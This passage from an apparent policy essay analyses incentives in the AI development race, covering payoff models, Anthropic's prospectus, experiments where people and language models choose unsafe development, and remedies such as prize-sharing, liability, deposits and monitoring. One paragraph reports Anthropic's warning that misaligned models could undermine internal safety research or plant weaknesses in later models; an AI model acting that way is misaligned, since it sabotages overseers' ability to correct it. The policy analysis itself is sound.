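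OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is harder to assess because its shares don't trade publicly. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's latest valuation as $852 billion. OpenAI too depends mainly on AI, so a similar calculation would probably attribute most of its value to future growth.

### Profits that disappear if the company slows down

Counting Anthropic's present business as an existing rent has a more basic problem. The ferry company earned its $2 million a year whether or not it skipped inspections, but an AI developer keeps its customers only while its models are good enough, and it may lose them by holding back.

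Suppose that the ferry company has a $40 million licence and is racing for another worth the same, but will lose part of its old business if a rival wins the new route. It gets that part only by winning, so the part belongs with the prize. The same formula as before then gives the following risks:

| Share of existing business lost if a rival wins | Existing rent | Effective prize | Chosen risk of disaster |
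|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $40 million | 11% |
| A quarter | $30 million | $50 million | 17% |
| Half | $20 million | $60 million | 23% |
| All | Nothing | $80 million | 33% |

The company in the last row has as much to lose as the company in the first row, but it accepts three times the risk. Its business gives it no more reason for caution than a contestant with no business has.

How far AI developers resemble the last row depends on how quickly customers leave. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Combined with the third-quarter figures, this implies that revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, then grew 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models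 were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others, though concerns about how it retained customers' data, and perhaps the season, also played a part. So Anthropic seems to have lost new business within months of falling behind. But revenue still rose by almost half, which suggests that few existing customers left. A developer that fell behind for a year might do much worse.

Anthropic's spending plans also make losing more expensive. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $900 billion of computing power from partners including Amazon and Google. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic lost the race, it might still have to pay for computers it no longer needed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lower payoff for the surviving loser widens the payoff gap and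 makes full safety less likely. Anthropic could presumably sell some of that capacity, but it would get a poor price if it was selling because demand had fallen short for everyone.

Anthropic also resembles the banks studied by Martynova and colleagues, which could fund larger gambles because their core businesses were profitable. Anthropic raised over $107 billion in November on the basis of its growth, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it would like to use debt in future. None of this shows that Anthropic is gambling recklessly. But profits from selling AI now help pay for the next stage of the race, so they can speed up the race while also giving the company more to protect.

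### Which accidents would cost a company its business

Existing profits can deter a developer only from accidents that would take those profits away. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity, that its models might act in harmful ways without human intervention, and that criminals might use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic also said the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

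Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks these events are. The point about insurance is more informative. A company worth $1.75 trillion that did $10 trillion of damage could pay for less than a fifth of it, even if a court took everything it had. For disasters of that size, a developer's own losses are a small fraction of the harm, as in the model of Choi and colleagues.

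Smaller failures threaten existing profits more directly. AI companies in the United States face a federal consumer-protection probe and lawsuits from several states, and any penalties would come out of money they already have. Careless developers can also lose customers. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do, because consumers find it harder to judge a product and may not suffer all the harm from its misuse. Anthropic focused on business customers early, which should make it more careful about failures those customers would notice.

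But much of the race now takes place inside the companies. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Customers don't see how a developer uses its own models, and CNAS regards internal use as particularly hard for governments to monitor. So a company could reasonably be strict about the products it sells while taking more risks with the systems it uses to build its next model. Martynova and colleagues found a similar split in their banking model, in which a bank screened its borrowers carefully while gambling elsewhere.

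CNAS also raises the possibility that a single AI provider could become so important that the government couldn't let it fail, as with some banks. The fear of losing its existing business would then do less to deter the provider from taking risks.

### Google and the companies that live from AI

Google should be a useful comparison because it earns large profits from search and advertising. If a disaster in its AI division would also destroy those businesses, the theory predicts that Google will be more careful than Anthropic or OpenAI.

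The prediction weakens if an accident would close only the AI division, since Google's search profits would survive. It might even reverse, because people can ask an AI assistant many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, so some of Google's profits may be at risk if it does not keep up. Google can also pay for a faster race. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion and that Anthropic's lead could therefore be short-lived.

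The companies' known conduct doesn't show the predicted difference. Google doesn't appear to be limiting its expansion to protect its other businesses. The clearest examples of restraint come from Anthropic, which has no such businesses. In April 2026, according to CNAS, it withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws. To improve security, it also delayed training a new model.

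This is weak evidence against the theory, because the companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people the company's conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to work there. And Anthropic has had to describe its risks and delays to investors in unusual detail, so we may know more about its restraint than about Google's.

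Google and Anthropic aren't fully separate contestants. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and bought some of its shares in the private sale that accompanied the public offering, so Google gets part of the prize if Anthropic wins. That should narrow the gap between Google's payoffs from winning and losing, though we can't tell by how much without knowing the size of its stake and how much it expects to earn from supplying Anthropic.

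### What the companies do and say about slowing down

Anthropic delayed a training run by more than a month to better protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes. It told investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue.

In Li Gan's race model, with the baseline figures and three evenly matched laboratories, a month's delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize were $300 billion, that would be worth about $5 billion. This is a rough estimate and probably overstates the cost of the actual delay, since Anthropic could continue other research in the meantime. But a company that cared only about speed wouldn't have accepted the delay without something in return.

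The delay protected Anthropic's lead as well as the public, because a rival that stole the model could have caught up at once. A company interested only in winning might have made the same choice. Withholding Mythos is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic gave up sales to the public. But it could still use the model internally, and a release that led to serious cyberattacks would have damaged its reputation with the business customers it depends on.

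Other evidence concerns how companies would respond to less careful rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

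Executives have described slowing down in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would be better but would need coordination. Amodei, on the same panel, blamed the difficulty on competition from geopolitical adversaries and was confident that he and Hassabis could reach an understanding if they were the only ones racing. In September Amodei published the essay *We must pace the frontier*, which argues that building AI too fast is reckless but that refusing to build it could leave it to authoritarian powers. The prospectus followed a month later. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will go ahead on its own with one part of that programme, evaluators embedded in the company, and will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

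These positions match the problem that the two ferry companies faced over hull inspections. A company in that position would sincerely support a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down by itself. (So would a company that wanted to look responsible and expected its rivals never to agree.)

### Competitive pressure and the size of the prize

All of this is evidence that rivals affect how fast AI developers move and how careful they think they can be without falling behind. It is much weaker evidence on whether a larger prize would make them take more risk. A clause that lets a company match a careless rival would make sense whether the company expected to gain $10 billion or $10 trillion from winning. To learn the effect of the prize, we would need to see how developers behaved when the expected reward changed but the number and strength of their rivals stayed the same.

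The fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 may not be a clear case of this. A lower share price also makes it harder to raise money, so a company might slow down because it could no longer pay for computers. Companies might also speed up to reassure nervous investors. Bill Gunderson, an investment manager quoted by The Korea Times, called Anthropic "a one-trick pony" that must become profitable soon. That sort of pressure can grow when the expected prize shrinks.

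The companies may also be racing for reasons other than profit, such as the belief that careful developers should stay in front so that the most capable systems are in responsible hands. Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. Someone who believes careful developers should lead might race just as hard if winning brought no money. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a strong belief that one's rivals are dangerous has the same effect as a large profit. That belief may be harder to weaken than the profit motive, because a cap on profits would not affect it.

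National rivalry is another reason developers might not slow down. Even if Hassabis and Amodei trusted each other to do so, they might continue because of competitors in China. CNAS similarly argues that governments' wish to stay ahead of strategic competitors can override concerns about misuse and loss of control. If national rivalry is the main cause, the prize that matters is military and political power, and changing what shareholders could earn would make little difference.

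Profit alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, a condition that would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Courts have since split over the designation. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could cause it significant harm however the case ends. The refusal may have helped Anthropic attract staff and some customers, but at the time the company risked a large amount of existing business to keep a limit on how others could use its models. This is evidence about its values, though it doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if it had to choose between safety and its own lead.

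Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. They also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest elects most of the directors. Outside shareholders would therefore collect most of the prize but have little say over how much risk to take. But the founders' stakes are still very large, and the company will need investors' goodwill to raise more money.

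### Experiments with an imaginary AI race

Researchers can hold motives like these constant in an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, the players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

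Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Among the 340 people who completed the experiment, they found no difference between these groups, even though the reference version of their model predicts unsafe choices 98 percent of the time at the lower risk and only 2 percent at the higher. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, also failed to predict their choices. A third group, added after the first results, faced a maximum risk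 of only 10 percent and chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others. So people responded to danger, but much less precisely than the theory assumes.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. If a player had chosen safe development in the previous round, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would switch to unsafe development.

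The paper's title refers to a different finding, and the evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen unsafe development, the relationship disappeared or reversed. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely. Falling behind may well make people take risks, as the weightlifting and mutual fund studies partly suggest, but this experiment adds only a little support.

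A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also responded differently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to act as an executive who liked risk, it took more risk in front than behind.

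Unsafe choices may reflect confusion about the game, so these figures don't rank the models by safety or provide evidence about the companies that made them. Pham and colleagues checked in detail whether one further model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the two options were renamed. Larger models may follow the game better, but if a model can't work out the state of the race, its unsafe choice isn't a decision to accept risk in order to win.

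The prize was 100 points in both experiments, so neither can show how a larger one would affect behavior. Under the game's rules, prize size could matter a great deal. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 points, nine from the rounds plus half the prize. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, that player wins outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected score to about 99. With a prize of 10 points, the same choice would raise it from 14 to about 18. To test whether people respond to this difference, researchers could assign the two prizes at random and keep everything else the same.

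## Ways to weaken the incentive to take risks

Making the prize smaller doesn't always make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the gap between the winner's and the loser's payoffs, relative to what the winner would lose in a disaster. A tax on the winner narrows the gap, but it also leaves the winner with less to lose. Giving the money to the loser narrows the gap further by raising the loser's payoff.

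The table compares these rules for two teams racing for $100 billion. As in the earlier examples, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, µ is 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. In the last column, each team also has a $50 billion business that it keeps if it loses the race.

| Rule | Chance of disaster, no other business | Chance of disaster, $50 billion business |
|---|---|---|
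| Winner keeps everything | 50% | 25% |
| Winner gives a third of the prize to the public | 50% | 13% |
| Winner gives a fifth of the prize to the loser | 33% | 0% |
| Winner gives a third of the prize to the loser | 0% | 0% |

Giving a third of the prize to the public doesn't change how much risk teams with no other business take, because losing is still as bad for them as a disaster. It halves the risk taken by teams that have something else to protect. Giving the same money to the loser reduces risk much more.

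### Promises to share a windfall

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because it will probably never earn such profits. Tan treats the clause as a treaty that guarantees the second company a share. The original proposal gives the money to the public instead, which is a weaker remedy by the arithmetic above. It might still help if a rival's leaders would be less bothered by losing if they knew the winner would spend its wealth on good causes.

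*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that companies would gain from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and would join more often when the race was more dangerous. Enforcing the clause is harder, because a court might have to collect the money from the richest company in history, whose shareholders would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. Companies that share their profits with rivals also have less reason to compete on price, and competition authorities may treat them as a cartel.

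### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI once limited its investors' share of the prize. In 2019 it was a nonprofit that needed outside money, so it set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit would get anything above that. An investor who invested $10 million could still receive $1 billion, so the cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale.

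In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on returns. The nonprofit kept control and about 26 percent of the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that the cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones.

The cap on shareholders' returns doesn't seem to have made OpenAI slow down. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, while the cap was in force, and set off much of the present race. This isn't surprising, because profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so OpenAI as a whole had as much to gain from winning as before. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so the cap didn't affect his own motives for racing.

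Tan shows that a company can have a strong motive to launch first even without profit. Suppose a company thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent, and a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion. Launching before the rival then reduces its expected loss by $20 billion. If launching costs $10 billion, the company will want to go first even if it can't sell the system at all. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who worry most about a disaster may be the most eager to race. If each company thinks its own system is safer, both will hurry, even though at least one is wrong.

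A cap can still slow a race by discouraging investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made part of a $40 billion funding round conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. If caps work mainly by discouraging investors, they will most affect developers that depend on outside money and will have little effect on a company like Google, which can pay for research out of its own profits.

### Whether smaller prizes reduce useful research

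In Naudé and Dimitri's model of a contest to build AGI, research spending depends on the reward. Each team wants to maximise its chance of building AGI, so it spends as much as it can without expecting to lose money. The table applies their formulas to a single team pursuing AGI worth $100 billion, whose chance of success cannot exceed 50 percent.

| Team's aim and reward | Research spending | Chance of building AGI |
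|---|---|---|
| Wants the most profit | $12 billion | 28% |
| Wants to win | $40 billion | 40% |
| Wants to win, with a $30 billion prize for a partial success | $55 billion | 42% |
| Wants to win, with a 20 percent tax on AGI | $30 billion | 38% |

A team that wants to win spends over three times as much as one that wants profit. The tax reduces the spending of the team that wants to win by a quarter, but lowers its chance of success by less than three percentage points, because the last few billion dollars add little to that chance.

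Naudé and Dimitri recommend an intermediate prize for an AI system that is advanced but not dominant. The prize would encourage teams to invest more, and Naudé and Dimitri expect this to improve the quality of the research. They acknowledge that it would also make AGI more likely and public control more urgent. But teams in their model can't choose between speed and safety, so the model can't show that teams would spend the extra money on making AGI safer. The intermediate prize is also added to the main one and doesn't go specifically to the loser, so unlike sharing the winner's prize, it doesn't make losing less painful at the winner's expense.

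Another proposal is a tax that rises with how "unfriendly" an AGI is, from 0 percent for the safest system to 100 percent for the most dangerous. In the example, a team that expected a rate of 80 percent or more would not start. Unlike a flat tax, this one rewards care, but the government would have to measure how safe a system is without waiting to see whether it causes a disaster.

Smaller rewards for winning may also delay useful discoveries. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, narrowing the gap between the prizes makes everyone work less. In protein research, however, the government-funded laboratories that gained little from being first to publish took longer over promising structures but did better work. For AI, the delay would be harmful if it held back new medicines, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much danger the extra time removes. Hvide's prize for the most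 moderate result would discourage risk-taking without reducing effort, but a developer can take a grave risk of disaster and still end up with a moderate product.

### Costs that only one company pays

Suppose two companies can each launch an AI system. Launching costs $10 billion, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A safe system is worth $30 billion to the company that launches first and nothing to the other. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe that costs each company $100 billion.

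A company expects to lose $6 billion if it goes first (0.8 × 30 − 10 − 0.2 × 100) and $20 billion if its rival does, so each wants to be first. If the catastrophe cost each company $1 trillion, the expected losses would be $186 billion and $200 billion. Going first would still be better by $14 billion, because a company would suffer the catastrophe no matter which company caused it.

This is the reason Tan finds that a shared loss doesn't deter anyone. A company prefers to go first when

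$$(1-2S)\,\pi V > I + (1-\pi)L$$

Here *V* is the value of a safe system, π is the chance that the system is safe, and *I* is the cost of launching. *S* is the share of the value that goes to the other company, and *L* is a liability that only the launching company pays if its system is unsafe. The formula includes liability and prize-sharing but not the shared loss from a catastrophe, because only the first two change the payoff from going first relative to following.

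| Rule | Value at which a company will go first |
|---|---|
| No rule | $12.5 billion |
| $50 billion liability | $25 billion |
| 30 percent share for the other company | $31 billion |
| Both rules | $62.5 billion |

If the companies counted the losses to both of them, they would launch only when a safe system was worth at least $62.5 billion. The liability and sharing rules together are just enough to produce that result. Liability alone would have to be $200 billion, twice each company's own loss from the catastrophe, and sharing alone would have to give the other company 40 percent of the value. If the companies shared the value equally, neither would ever want to go first, because each would prefer the other to pay for the launch.

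### When damages exceed a company's assets

Liability deters risk-taking only up to the amount that a company can pay. Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets and an accident would do $500 billion of damage. Reducing the chance of the accident from 2 to 1 percent would save the public an expected $5 billion but save the company only $0.5 billion, so the company would spend no more than $0.5 billion on it.

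Tan accepts that no company could pay for the damage from global ruin and thinks liability is most useful for severe but survivable accidents. Tan proposes that companies deposit money with an independent custodian before launching. A company that launched without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, even if nothing went wrong.

If a company lost its deposit whenever it launched without a certificate, the deposit could be smaller than Tan calculates. Under Tan's formula, the company loses it only if its system turns out to be unsafe. For the company in the example, a sure loss of $40 billion would deter a launch as well as a 20 percent chance of losing $200 billion. But the rule would depend on reliable certification, because a company that could get an unsafe system certified would keep its deposit.

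A deposit that a company loses in a disaster has the same effect as an existing rent. For the ferry company chasing a second $40 million licence, a $40 million deposit would lower the chosen risk from 11 to about 5 percent if a disaster destroyed both licences. If a disaster left the second licence intact, the deposit would lower the risk from 25 to about 6 percent. The reduction is larger in that case because the company has little to lose without the deposit.

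Deposits also have drawbacks. Hellmann and colleagues found that holding expensive capital can reduce a bank's future profits so much that it becomes more willing to gamble, and a large deposit can do the same to a developer. A deposit of tens of billions of dollars would also keep smaller developers out. Polborn and Li Gan disagree about whether keeping them out would make the race safer.

### The threshold between racing and restraint

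Tan's result assumes that if one company waits, its rival will launch anyway. If the rival might wait too, the shared loss matters again. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this case for two countries, such as the United States and China, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety.

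The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that holds back still arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the expected harm from a more dangerous AGI. A country whose rival holds back therefore gains by accelerating if

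$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

The left side is the increase in the accelerating country's chance of being first, multiplied by the payoff gap. Suppose being first is worth $10 trillion, being second is worth $4 trillion, and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of $1.8 trillion. If *c* is smaller than that, both countries accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is larger, neither country wants to start the race.

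Halving the payoff gap would halve the threshold to $0.9 trillion, and so would raising *x* to 0.35, which would make acceleration less decisive. If being first were worth $20 trillion and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to $4.8 trillion. Adding the same amount to *A* and *B* would not change the threshold.

Even when *c* is above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium. A country whose rival is already accelerating will bear the cost whatever it does, so *c* does not affect its decision, just as the catastrophe does not in Tan's model. To avoid racing, the countries need a way to assure each other that neither will accelerate. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such a disaster could make restraint possible by convincing both countries that *c* is higher than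 they had thought.

Abraham and colleagues also model the countries developing AI over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If *c* is $1.2 trillion, it is $0.6 trillion too low to make restraint stable when countries decide only once. Over many rounds, restraint can still be stable if accelerating costs a country something in the meantime, for instance by diverting money from products that people would buy now. A cost of $67 billion per round is enough if each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, but the required cost rises to $600 billion if the chance is 50 percent. By this reasoning, countries will find restraint harder to maintain as AGI comes closer.

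The model leaves out firms and assumes that governments control the pace of development. It also assumes that both countries have the same estimate of the danger. A country that thinks *c* is small will accelerate even if the other is convinced that restraint is best.

### Why firms may stop when rivals can see them

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep profiting from the technology they have built.

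A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as

$$\text{proportional growth in its profit} > \text{hazard rate}$$

If another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3 percent, the company continues when the chance of disaster that month is 2 percent but stops when it is 4 percent.

As in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, multiplying all profits by ten does not change how much risk firms take, because the disaster would also destroy ten times as much. A flat tax on AI profits would therefore not change these firms' decisions, and neither would a boom that raised all profits in proportion. A tax would change their decisions if they could also lose something untaxed, such as another business.

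The incentive to take risks depends on how much a firm gains from being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market that grows more valuable as their technology improves. If they always split it equally, they stop when the cumulative chance of disaster reaches 22 percent. If a lead of one unit of technology gives a firm 73 percent of the market, they can go on until the chance reaches 78 percent. The total size of the market doesn't affect either figure.

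When the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop than continue, provided the other stops too. If each can see what the other does, they don't need an agreement to stop. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and will then want to stop too, so neither continues past this point. This argument depends on stopping being permanent, but an AI company can restart a training run. The threat of a restart could sustain either a longer race or an earlier halt.

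### Slow detection and distrust

Stopping is risky for a firm if its rival may not notice for some time. Until the rival notices, it keeps taking the firm's customers and the danger continues. The rival may also never stop. Fudenberg and Koh include both problems in a version of the model where the danger stays constant.

Suppose that a year of development raises a firm's own profits by about 20 percent, lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and carries a 22 percent chance of disaster. The firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year. If both stop now, each firm's future profits are worth 8.3 years of current profits. If both keep developing until disaster strikes, they are worth 3.7 years. A firm that stops now while its rival never stops has future profits worth 2.1 years.

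The table shows how confident each firm must be that its rival is the kind that would stop.

| Average time before a rival notices | Confidence needed to stop first | Confidence needed to stop on an agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26% | 98% |
| 1 year | 37% | 82% |
| 2 years | 49% | 72% |
| 5 years | 85% | 58% |
| 10 years | No amount is enough | 51% |

Quick detection makes a firm more willing to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow. But it makes an agreement to stop on the same day harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting if detection is quick. So if developers can monitor each other well, having one stop first and the others follow seems more promising than a common deadline. If they can't, a deadline may be the only arrangement that works.

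If a firm has less confidence than both columns require, neither it nor its rival ever stops, so the disaster is certain to happen eventually. With more confidence, the firms can do much better. If detection takes a year on average and each firm is 75 percent confident in the other, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. They may still go somewhat too far, because each would rather stop second.

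Hassabis and Amodei have said that their companies would slow down if others did. In this model, such a statement is useful if rivals believe it, even without an enforceable agreement. But a company that intends never to stop could say the same thing, so the statement alone may not do much to convince rivals.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep to a safe pace by each threatening to race forever if the other exceeds it. Fudenberg and Koh find that this threat is weaker when firms learn of each other's new models only at release. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

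In the earlier example, profits grew by 4 percent a year when both firms went at full speed, and safety advanced half as fast as capability. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 8 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 4 percent, and firms discount at 10 percent. The longest delay at which they can keep to the safe pace then depends on how dangerous it is to exceed that pace.

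| Annual risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay before rivals find out |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Firms race even without a delay |
| 2.1% | 8 months |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8 years |
| 4% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. In that case, independent evaluators inside a company could make restraint possible by reporting the company's progress before a release. This openness would not guarantee restraint, because racing is an equilibrium at every delay in the table. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if firms counted the harm a disaster would do to society as well as their own lost profits.

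More openness can also encourage risk-taking near the end of a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring lets companies relax while their rivals are far from a usable system, but a company that learns its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that coming second is less alarming. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that openness can be dangerous when rivals are close and a small lead decides the contest.

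### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Li Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. The controls could still make development safer at a given speed. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent under a common pace.

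Audits might also help slow the race if they showed rivals how far each company's unreleased models had advanced. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures wouldn't show this. In Gan's model, developers that immediately published all their research on capabilities would slow to the common pace, but one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. Publishing everything would also give the research to developers abroad. All six signatories are American, so even an accord that limited their speed would leave them competing with foreign companies that had made no such commitment.
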